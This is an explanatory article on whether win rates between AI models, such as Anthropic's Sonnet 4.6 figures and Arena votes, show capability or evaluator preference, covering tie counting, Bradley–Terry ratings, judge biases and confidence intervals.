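# Do win rates over a predecessor show a more capable AI model, or one that evaluators like better?

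## How a win rate between two models is produced

A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge prefers one AI model's answer to another's. Developers often publish one when they release a new language model, usually comparing it with its predecessor, the earlier model in the same line. Anthropic published two win rates when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Users of Claude Code, the company's tool for handing programming work to a model, preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, "roughly 70% of the time". They preferred it 59% of the time to Opus 4.5, the November 2025 flagship from Anthropic's more expensive Opus line.

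Anthropic said the comparison took place in Claude Code during "early testing" and gave some of the users' reasons. Users reported that Sonnet 4.6 read the existing code before changing it, duplicated less of it, and made fewer false claims of success. The company did not give the number of users or comparisons, or describe the tasks. It also did not say whether users knew which model they were using, how it handled cases where they had no preference, or whether one comparison covered a single reply or a longer session. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its testing, does not list the Claude Code comparison. Early testers may also be an unusual group. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), which concerns a different model, Opus 4.6, describes a small set of customers who try a model on their own work in the days before release.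 These customers would normally know that they have the new model.

These omissions matter because each concerns a step at which the number could have come out differently.

### One comparison, step by step

Arena, a public website where visitors vote on models' answers, has the best-documented procedure. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in 2026. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

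A comparison begins with a prompt, the question or task that both models receive. Arena offers no preset questions, so visitors write their own, while other evaluators draw from a fixed list. The prompt mix is the proportion of each kind of task, such as coding, poetry or travel planning, across many comparisons.

Each model then produces an answer. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the judge sees only one of the many answers the model might have given. The answer also depends on the model's settings. In *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported that Sonnet 4.6, at its maximum effort setting, used 280 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a test of office tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 had used 58 million. At a lower effort setting, the test would have compared different answers under the same two model names.

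Next the evaluator hides the models' names, because a voter who knows which model is newer may expect it to be better. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations in which the name of a model or its developer appeared. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the rankings.

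The evaluator should also randomise which answer comes first, because some judges favour answers in a particular position. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) used Phi-4, a small language model, as the judge (an "LLM judge") to choose the better of two text continuations. Phi-4 chose the first continuation 58.1% of the time. If two models were equally good and the evaluator always put the new one first, this bias would give the new model a win rate of about 58%, which is close to what Anthropic reported against Opus 4.5. Randomising the order cancels out the bias on average. The experimenters went further and showed Phi-4 every pair in both orders, counting a win only when it chose the same model both times.

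Finally, the judge votes. An Arena visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The evaluator repeats this process over many prompts and averages the results.

### The formula and its three inputs

Written out, the average is

win rate = Σ p(x) · q(x)

where the sum runs over all prompts x, p(x) is the share of the prompt mix that x makes up, and q(x) is the probability that the judge prefers the new model's answer on that prompt. Since answers vary from draw to draw, q(x) is itself an average over the answers that each model might give. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the same definition in the language of probability distributions.

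A win rate depends on the prompts, the judge and the answers, so a developer who changes any of them may get a different win rate for the same two models.

The win rate between two models depends on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game-programming tasks in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. With those two figures in the formula, four programming prompts for every film prompt give GPT-4 an overall win rate of 88%, while the reverse mix gives 62%, even though the models are the same.

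The win rate can also depend on who judges. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students re-judge a sample of Arena votes, checking facts as they went. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate over a smaller Llama 2 model was 81.2% among Arena's voters, but 89.4% for one student and 86.9% for the other.

### What happens to ties

The formula leaves open how to count ties. Suppose a new model is compared with its predecessor 100 times and wins 35, loses 25 and ties 40. There are at least four ways to turn that record into a headline figure.

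| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Count only outright wins, out of all comparisons | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (35 + 20) / 100 | 55% |
| Leave ties out | 35 / 60 | 58% |
| Count wins and ties together | (35 + 40) / 100 | 75% |

Evaluators use different rows of this table. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that Chiang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Its public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks.

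Forty ties in a hundred is within the range that voters produce. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes and found that roughly 30–40% of each were draws. Suppose 35% of the Claude Code comparisons behind the Sonnet 4.6 claim had ended in ties. If Anthropic left those ties out, a 70% win rate would mean that users picked the new model outright in about 46% of all comparisons, and counting ties as half would give 63%. If Anthropic divided by all comparisons, ties included, 70% understates the lead, because part of the remaining 30% would be ties and not defeats. The announcement is consistent with either method.

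Tang and colleagues argue that ties depend mostly on the question, not on whether the two models are equally good. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two competent models tend to give the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A prompt mix full of easy questions will therefore produce many ties. When each tie counts as half a win, this pulls the win rate towards 50% even if the new model is much better at hard questions.

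The share of ties also depends on the judge. GPT-4.1, as the judge in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties, far fewer than human voters do. Phi-4 declared a tie in only 0.3% of its verdicts, but 22.8% of its matches were recorded as ties because the experimenters counted a match as a tie whenever Phi-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Those ties reflect inconsistency in the judge. A gap between a human win rate and an LLM judge's win rate may therefore come from how ties were counted, so comparing the two requires knowing the tie rule for each.

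### From percentages to ratings

A leaderboard with a hundred models cannot easily print a win rate for every pair. Most compress the votes into one score per model, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a single strength. If d is model A's strength minus model B's, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

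If the two models have equal strengths, A's predicted probability of winning is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's strength increases relative to the other model's. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths. Adding ten to every strength changes no prediction, so the leaderboard's zero point has to be set by convention.

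Arena once published Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Elo updates two scores after each game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, which means that the order of the games affects the outcome. That suits a chess player whose strength changes over the years. A released model usually stays as it is, and Chiang and colleagues moved to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once, because it gives better statistical estimates. The site kept a chess-like scale, however, and an Elo-style rating is a Bradley–Terry strength stretched to fit it. On that scale

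rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

where p is the expected win rate. A gap of 100 points corresponds to about 64%. Anthropic's 70% converts to about 147 points and its 59% to about 63.

For a sense of size, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample table computed from votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stands at 1124 and its lighter sibling, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1061. That is also a gap of 63 points. (The code attaches a confidence interval to each rating, and an extension can adjust for the length and formatting of answers.)

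Converting a percentage into points does not solve the problem of ties. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so someone has to decide how to treat them before fitting it. In the example above, leaving out ties gave 70% and counting each as half a win gave 63%, so the same votes yield a gap of either 147 points or about 92. Statisticians have extended the model to predict ties directly. Ameli and colleagues tried two classic extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, on Arena's data, and both missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Both also assume that ties become more common as two competitors get closer in strength, but Tang and colleagues found little sign of that pattern. Ameli and colleagues got a far better fit when they let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair.

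### Direct and inferred comparisons

Ratings also give a win rate for two models that were never compared directly. Zhang and Ranganath give the arithmetic in a footnote. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C about 78% of the time. The calculation multiplies odds of 1.5 to 1 by odds of 2.33 to 1, which gives 3.5 to 1.

Anthropic's two figures come from users comparing Sonnet 4.6 directly with each of the older models. If the new model beats Sonnet 4.5 by 147 points and Opus 4.5 by 63, then Opus 4.5 should beat Sonnet 4.5 by 84 points, or about 62% of the time. That may well be right, but the announcement doesn't report a direct comparison between those two models, and the inference holds only if one number per model captures everything that decides a vote. It can fail if a model does well against verbose rivals and badly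 against terse ones, or if it meets one opponent mainly on coding prompts and another mainly on poems.

Early Arena data allow a rough check on win rates inferred from a common opponent, because Chiang and colleagues published the win rate for every pair among a dozen models. GPT-4 Turbo beat its predecessor, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, in 68% of 2,564 direct battles. Inferring that win rate from each model's results against GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 70%, and using Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gives 69%, both close to the direct result. Using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gives only 59%, which corresponds to a lead about half as large in rating points as the direct result implies. Chance may explain much of that gap, because the estimate rests on 157 battles for one model and 409 for the other.

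Sonnet 4.6 has an inferred win rate over Sonnet 4.5 as well as a direct one. The inferred rate comes from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the GDPval test, in which models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets and an LLM judge compares them. Artificial Analysis used the models' ratings, 1633 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1276 for Sonnet 4.5, to calculate an expected win rate of more than 85%. Anthropic reported the same ratings in its system card. The 357-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 89%.

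The win rate is 70% in one comparison and well over 85% in the other. Both can be right, because the prompts, the judge and the answers all differed. The first figure is a tally of choices made by Claude Code's users on whatever they were working on. The second is calculated from a fitted rating scale and is based on 220 office tasks, which the new model answered at maximum effort. The judge for those tasks in early 2026 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

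Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the test, which uses a panel of judges and fixes the rating of one reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A rating of 1633 on that scale can't be compared with the 1633 from February 2026.

### Capability and preference

Readers usually want a win rate to measure capability, meaning what a model can do correctly or successfully by a standard that does not depend on whether the judge likes the answer. Examples of such standards are whether a program passes its tests and whether an answer matches a known correct one (the ground truth). Evaluator preference is whatever makes a judge choose one answer over another, which may include correctness as well as length, tone, layout, or agreement with what the judge already believed.

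A vote records which answer a judge picked but not why, so even a large number of votes can't show whether judges preferred a model for its accuracy or its manner. Suppose the new model gets 70 votes in 100 comparisons. Perhaps it alone was right on 40 prompts and won all of them, while on the other 60 the models were equally right and the judges chose effectively at random, giving it another 30 votes. Or perhaps the models were equally right on every prompt, and the judges simply liked the new model's manner in 70 cases. The new model could even be the less accurate one, if it alone was wrong on ten prompts and no judge noticed.

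Many comparisons give correctness no chance to decide the matter in the first place. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had LLM judges compare answers to benchmark questions for which the correct answer was on file. In almost 60% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so something else had to settle the vote. (Over whole rankings, they found, the votes still put models in nearly the same order as accuracy did. They could establish this only because they had the correct answers to check against.)

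Zhang and Ranganath prove that a win rate is the only evaluation, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, that meets two conditions. The evaluation must rise whenever judges become more likely to prefer the model's answer, and it must weight each prompt and each answer by how often it comes up. This is a good reason to summarise preference data with a win rate rather than another statistic. But the result holds whether or not the judges preferred correct answers.

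Asking judges for their reasons, as Anthropic did, helps a little. Some of the reasons Claude Code users gave could be checked, such as the new model making fewer false claims of success, but the users gave impressions rather than counts. Other reasons, such as the new model being less frustrating over long sessions, describe the users' experience and can't be checked against a correct answer.

When comparing Sonnet 4.6 with the older flagship, Opus 4.5, users chose Sonnet 59% of the time, even though Opus was level or very slightly ahead on two automatically graded coding benchmarks in Anthropic's system card. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Sonnet 4.6 solved 79.6% and Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, they scored 59.1% and 59.8%. Users may have been responding to something useful that the benchmarks leave out,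 since they rated Sonnet better at following instructions and less prone to overengineering. Or they may have found it more pleasant to work with, while the code was no better. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have needed to record with each vote whether the code worked and did what the user had asked.

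## Three views of what a win rate shows

Readers interpret a win rate in three ways when there is no record of whether the preferred answers were correct. The capability view is that voters can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, so their votes are evidence of capability. The taste view is that votes mostly reflect taste. The more cautious fitness view is that a win rate measures how well a model suits particular people doing particular tasks. On this view, calling the new model better would need separate evidence.

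### The capability view

The case for trusting votes began with criticism of benchmarks. Chiang and colleagues found several faults in the usual kind, a fixed list of questions with known correct answers. The questions are rarely open-ended, so they miss much of what people want from a chatbot. They also stay the same for years and can leak into the text on which developers train new models, and a high score may then reflect memorization. For many complex tasks, nobody can write a definitive correct answer.

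Arena's founders proposed replacing the fixed list with whatever visitors wanted to ask. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found about 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. A developer can't train a model on the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, and a model that is good at only one thing won't win across such a wide range of topics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of Arena, later put the count at over 3 million votes.

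Individual voters can be careless without ruining the result. If each voter picks the more capable model only 55% of the time, the chance that it is behind after 1,000 independent votes is less than one in a thousand. Blind voting also keeps a model's reputation out of the result, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against more careful judges. They took 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced either a small Llama 2 model or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave them to graduate students at Berkeley, who did not know which model was which. The students fact-checked the answers with a search engine, at three to five minutes a battle. The models are long out of date, but the exercise is still the founding evidence for Arena. The table gives the agreement rates, with a second figure in brackets for comparison: the agreement to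 expect if each judge had picked GPT-4 Turbo at his or her usual rate without looking at the answers. (The bracketed figures follow from the published win rates and ignore ties.)

| Judges compared | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Arena voters and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

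Chiang and colleagues described the 72–83% agreement between voters and experts as high, and noted that the experts sometimes disagreed with each other too, mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. The bracketed figures make the result look weaker. GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so even judges who ignored the answers would have agreed often. In one of the four comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was no higher than it would have been between such judges.

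The overall win rates are better evidence for the capability view. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. The gap between voters and experts was similar when the opponent was Llama 2. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In this sample, then, careless voting made a real lead look smaller. But GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead of both opponents, so these results don't show how careless voters choose between two equally accurate models when one presents its answers better.

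### Do shared biases cancel?

In response to the worry about presentation, defenders of the capability view argue that a win rate depends only on differences between two models, so a bias that helps both equally doesn't affect it. For example, if voters like long answers, but the new model and its predecessor write at the same length, neither gains an advantage.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains a formula that shows when this works. It adds bias terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

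probability that A beats B = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a difference between models into a probability. The θ terms are the two models' abilities, γ is the advantage of the position in which A's answer appears, and each λ is the judge's liking for that model apart from its ability. Randomising the order balances out γ on average, but the λ terms cancel only if they are equal. If they differ by 0.85, one of two equally able models will win 70% of the time, the win rate Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5.

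So the argument depends on whether the new model differs from the old one in features that judges happen to like. Models from one developer may well share a style, which would help the biases cancel. But developers often change a model's style between versions, and a change that pleases judges directly affects the λ terms.

The argument is also stronger for a long ranking than for a single pair. Remeli and Hardt defend it for rankings, arguing that style and bias can distort the measured size of a gap between models but have far less effect on their order. Most pairs in a ranking of twenty models are far apart, and a modest bias won't reverse them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study of text ranking by Brocai and Becker in which judges disagreed mainly about pairs of similar quality. That limits the damage to a leaderboard, but a new model and its predecessor may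 be similar in quality. The same paper also cites a 2025 result that a biased judge can disturb a ranking even when its individual verdicts are highly accurate.

Adding judges also doesn't help if they share the bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, several LLM judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five did no better than the best single judge. The arithmetic about 1,000 careless voters doesn't apply here because it assumed that their errors were independent.

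### The taste view

Surge AI criticizes Arena in an essay titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Surge sells human evaluation of AI models, so it stands to gain if developers stop relying on free public votes. It complains that "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming" and then click on the answer they like the look of. According to Surge, the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers and add bold headings, bullet points and emojis.

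Surge reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two examples it published, the voter preferred an answer that said a line from *The Wizard of Oz* comes when Dorothy first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said it comes when she arrives in Oz. In the other example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer had pointed out the difference.

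The examples show that voters sometimes reward plain errors. The 52% is harder to interpret because it counts how often Surge disagreed with the voters, and on many prompts sensible people will disagree about which answer is better. Surge nonetheless headed it "52% Wrong". Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with the voters on 17–27% of battles. Surge's much higher figure could mean that voters had become less careful, that its sample contained more closely matched models, or that it counted ties differently.

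Surge's explanation is about incentives. Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers, and nobody removes them for repeatedly missing errors. Surge thinks no statistical correction can make up for that. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay in January 2026, one commenter agreed that unpaid people don't care enough to read closely. Another replied that payment is the wrong incentive too, since paid raters will try to maximise their pay rather than the quality of their ratings.

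Experiments on LLM judges provide more systematic evidence for the taste view. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

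These correlations are less damning than they look. The correctness score was the judge's own opinion, so a judge that liked an answer may have given it higher scores on everything. The correlations also can't show that style drove the overall verdict, because a judge that liked an answer for other reasons could have raised its style score.

To deal with that problem, the researchers next damaged the answers of the top-scoring model in their set in one way at a time, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Changing one important fact in every answer, for instance from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

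The changes weren't equal in size, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual change affected only one. Heavy compression may also have removed useful content. Still, the model kept 87% of its score with one important fact wrong in every answer. The judge either failed to detect the errors or penalized them only lightly, and in both cases its win rates would be a poor guide to accuracy.

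Feuer and colleagues also made something close to a comparison between a model and its predecessor. They tested three small models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The largest change was in a model trained on a dataset called Magpie. Its win rate against the GPT-4 baseline rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its instruction-following score barely changed, and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. The other two models' win rates also rose, and their world knowledge scores fell by a point or two. The win rates alone would have suggested that all three models had improved a lot, even though none scored higher on world knowledge.

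How far this applies to human voters is uncertain. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found that Arena's human votes correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests that have correct answers, while LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. This pattern fits the taste view, but with only eight models and a correlation of 0.65, the true relationship could be very close or almost absent. The researchers also warned against assuming that every LLM-judged test has the same biases, because they had studied only one.

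### InstructGPT

Both sides can cite in their support one of the best-known preference results, from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, continued whatever text a user gave it, and often did not do what the user had asked. To fix this, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank the models' attempts. It trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting models were called InstructGPT.

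Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points.

On the capability view, the contractors were right to prefer InstructGPT, because a model that does the task is more capable, in the sense that matters to a user, than one that doesn't. In an example the researchers chose to make this point, GPT-3 and the large InstructGPT were asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Some of the improvement could also be checked. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT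 models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The taste view starts from the size of the small model. It had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so it is hard to believe that it knew more, but it had been trained on the preferences of people much like those who then judged it. The 21% figure pools InstructGPT models of different sizes, so it does not show that the small one was reliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT models generally improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Preference training also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much, but not all, of that loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

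The large InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 dropped from 85% to 71% when researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples of instructions being followed. That cuts the lead from about 300 rating points to about 156, so nearly half of it came from abilities that GPT-3 already had but did not show without help. Whether bringing out a hidden ability counts as an increase in capability is partly a matter of definition. The new model could do more for a customer who would never have written the careful prompt, but much of its 85% win rate is not evidence that it had learned anything new.

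### The fitness view

Ouyang and colleagues' interpretation was narrower than either of these. They wrote that they had fitted the model to a "specific human reference group for a specific application". By their description, the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

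People who take the fitness view think every win rate should come with such a description. With it, the number is a sound measurement of how often these people prefer the new model for these tasks. Extending the result to other people or tasks requires more evidence, and the InstructGPT researchers collected a little. They hired contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. They also tried prompts that customers had written for the old GPT-3 models, and the results did not change much.

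The same study gives a good reason to match the test to the use. OpenAI trained two other versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, which are large collections of academic language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. Academic collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A test with an answer key would have measured something objective, but not what most of these customers used the model for.

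Several newer leaderboards define their users or tasks in advance. *DSArena* (2026) describes three: Copilot Arena, which collects votes from programmers inside their coding software; SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature; and DSArena, which covers complete data-analysis projects. DSArena also records voters' reasons and whether the analysis ran, so its researchers can compare what people liked with what worked. For the HUMAINE leaderboard, the research-participant company Prolific specifies the people instead of the tasks, recruiting participants in the UK and the US to compare models blind. Arena's founders acknowledged that their voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that questions typed into a chat site may not resemble professional use.

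### What Zhang and Ranganath proved

A proof by Zhang and Ranganath supports the fitness view. It shows that only a form of win rate meets two requirements, which, when stated exactly, reveal how much the proof assumes.

The requirement called preference-consistency concerns the simplest comparison, in which each model gives one fixed answer to a single prompt. In this case, the new model's score must depend only on q, the probability that the judge prefers its answer, and must rise when q rises. The score can therefore be written as h(q), where h is any strictly increasing function.

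Prevalence-consistency requires the overall score to weight each kind of prompt by how common it is. If 80% of prompts are about coding and 20% about poetry, the overall score must be 0.8 times the coding score plus 0.2 times the poetry score. Answers must be weighted the same way, so an answer that a model gives on a tenth of its attempts must get a weight of one tenth.

The result follows quickly. Any evaluation, however complicated, is a mixture of the simplest comparisons, each with one prompt and two answers. Prevalence-consistency makes the overall score a weighted average over them, and preference-consistency fixes the score of each as h(q). So the score has to be

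score = average of h(q) over the prompts and both models' answers

If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Every other score breaks one of the requirements or uses information from outside the preferences.

The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A beats the predecessor 99% of the time on half the prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, while model B beats it 75% of the time on all of them. The ordinary win rate puts B ahead, 75% to 72%. If h converts each probability to log-odds, which gives extra weight to near-certain wins, A leads with an average of 2.2 to B's 1.1. Both scores satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not even determine which model evaluators like better.

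The proof also takes the prompts, the predecessor and the judge as given. Zhang and Ranganath say that the evaluator specifies the prompts and the competing models, and that the setting in which the evaluator collects votes determines the preferences. The proof still holds if the judge always votes for the longer answer, but the win rate is then the share of comparisons in which the new model wrote more. Concluding that the preferred model is more capable requires the added premise that this judge tends to prefer correct answers on these prompts, and only evidence can support that premise.

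Some evaluators will also have reason to reject prevalence-consistency. A hospital may care more about the one answer in a thousand that could kill a patient than about a model's typical answer. The hospital can give dangerous topics more weight in the prompt mix, but under the theorem's rules a rare terrible answer still counts only in proportion to how often it occurs.

The fitness view also has a problem, as Surge's cake-pan example shows. The voter presumably belonged to the right population and had asked a question that mattered to them, yet still chose the answer that would have spoiled the cake. If "fitness" means what people prefer when they vote, the win rate measures it by definition. But if it means what serves their purposes, the fitness view needs evidence about correctness, as the capability view does.

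### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can answer:

- Is the new model's lead larger than two equally good models would produce by chance?
- When one answer is right and the other wrong, how often does the judge choose the right one?
- How much of the lead would remain if the two models' answers did not differ in length, formatting or flattery?
- Does the new model keep its lead when the prompt mix changes?
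- Do members of the public, experts and LLM judges prefer the same model, and by similar margins?
- When developers train or select models to win votes, do the models also improve on tasks with checkable answers?
- Do people produce better professional work with the model that wins the comparisons?

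## Whether the lead is larger than the noise

A new model that wins 55 of 100 comparisons may be no more popular than its predecessor. If judges liked the two models equally, 37% of such tests would still produce a split at least that uneven. With 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the same win rate, that share falls below 1%.

### A confidence interval for 55%

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a win rate w from n independent votes without ties,

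standard error = √(w(1 − w) / n)

95% interval = w ± 1.96 × standard error

With 100 votes and a win rate of 55%, the standard error is √(0.2475 / 100), or about 0.05, so the interval is 55% plus or minus 10 points. With 1,000 votes it is plus or minus 3 points. The smaller test is compatible with anything from 45% to 65%, while the larger one rules out an even split. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many votes. (Counting ties as half a win narrows the interval a little. A record of 35 wins, 25 losses and 40 ties gives 55% plus or minus 7.5 points.)

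By this standard, Sonnet 4.6's reported 59% win rate over Opus 4.5 would need about 115 independent comparisons to rule out an even split, and its 70% win rate over Sonnet 4.5 would need just over 20. Both are small samples, but Anthropic did not say how many comparisons it had.

An evaluator planning a test needs more votes than these figures suggest. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 380 votes has only an even chance of excluding 50%, because the observed win rate will be below 55% about half the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the conventional target of an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which takes about 780 votes at a true win rate of 55%. Many published gaps miss that target, even on large tests whose questions have correct answers. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, four of the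 nine gaps between adjacent models missed it. The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

### Votes that repeat one another

The formula assumes that every vote is independent, but people often vote more than once, and evaluators often collect several votes on the same prompt. Suppose 100 people cast ten votes each. Someone who likes short answers will probably favour the terser model all ten times. If everyone always voted the same way, the 1,000 votes would contain no more information than 100. In less extreme cases, a common approximation is

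effective number of votes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 votes are worth about 357. The interval around 55% widens from 3 points either side to just over 5, and an even split is possible again.

Repeated votes on one prompt have the same effect. If the new model happens to give a good answer and ten people vote on it, they are all rewarding the same luck. Extra votes on the same prompts can't remove the noise from the choice of prompts. In a similar example from Miller, a model answers each test question several times. A second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

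The remedy is to resample whole people or whole prompts instead of single votes. With 100 voters, the evaluator draws 100 names at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps all the votes of each person drawn, recalculates the win rate, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these win rates forms the interval. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resamples whole research papers this way 5,000 times, because the same paper appears in many of its comparisons.

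The size of the correction varies widely. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on another. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals written by language models, reports intervals 11–27% wider after resampling by shared context, with no change in the ranking. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that the variance of votes in a large older Arena dataset was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce, which would make intervals about 30% wider. In a newer, smaller Arena dataset, the ratio was only 1.13.

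Resampling can't detect an error that all the votes share. For instance, a different LLM judge or a reworded instruction might produce a different win rate, and collecting more verdicts from the original judge won't reveal this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows with Arena data that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they kept narrowing without accounting for the choice of judge and wording.

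### What one number per model leaves out

A lead on a leaderboard usually comes from Bradley–Terry ratings, which assume that A's results against B and B's results against C settle how A will do against C. Votes need not follow that rule. Suppose a developer has released three versions of a model, and an evaluator tests them on equal numbers of three kinds of prompt. The judges always agree, and they rank the versions like this:

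| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Writing | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Factual questions | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

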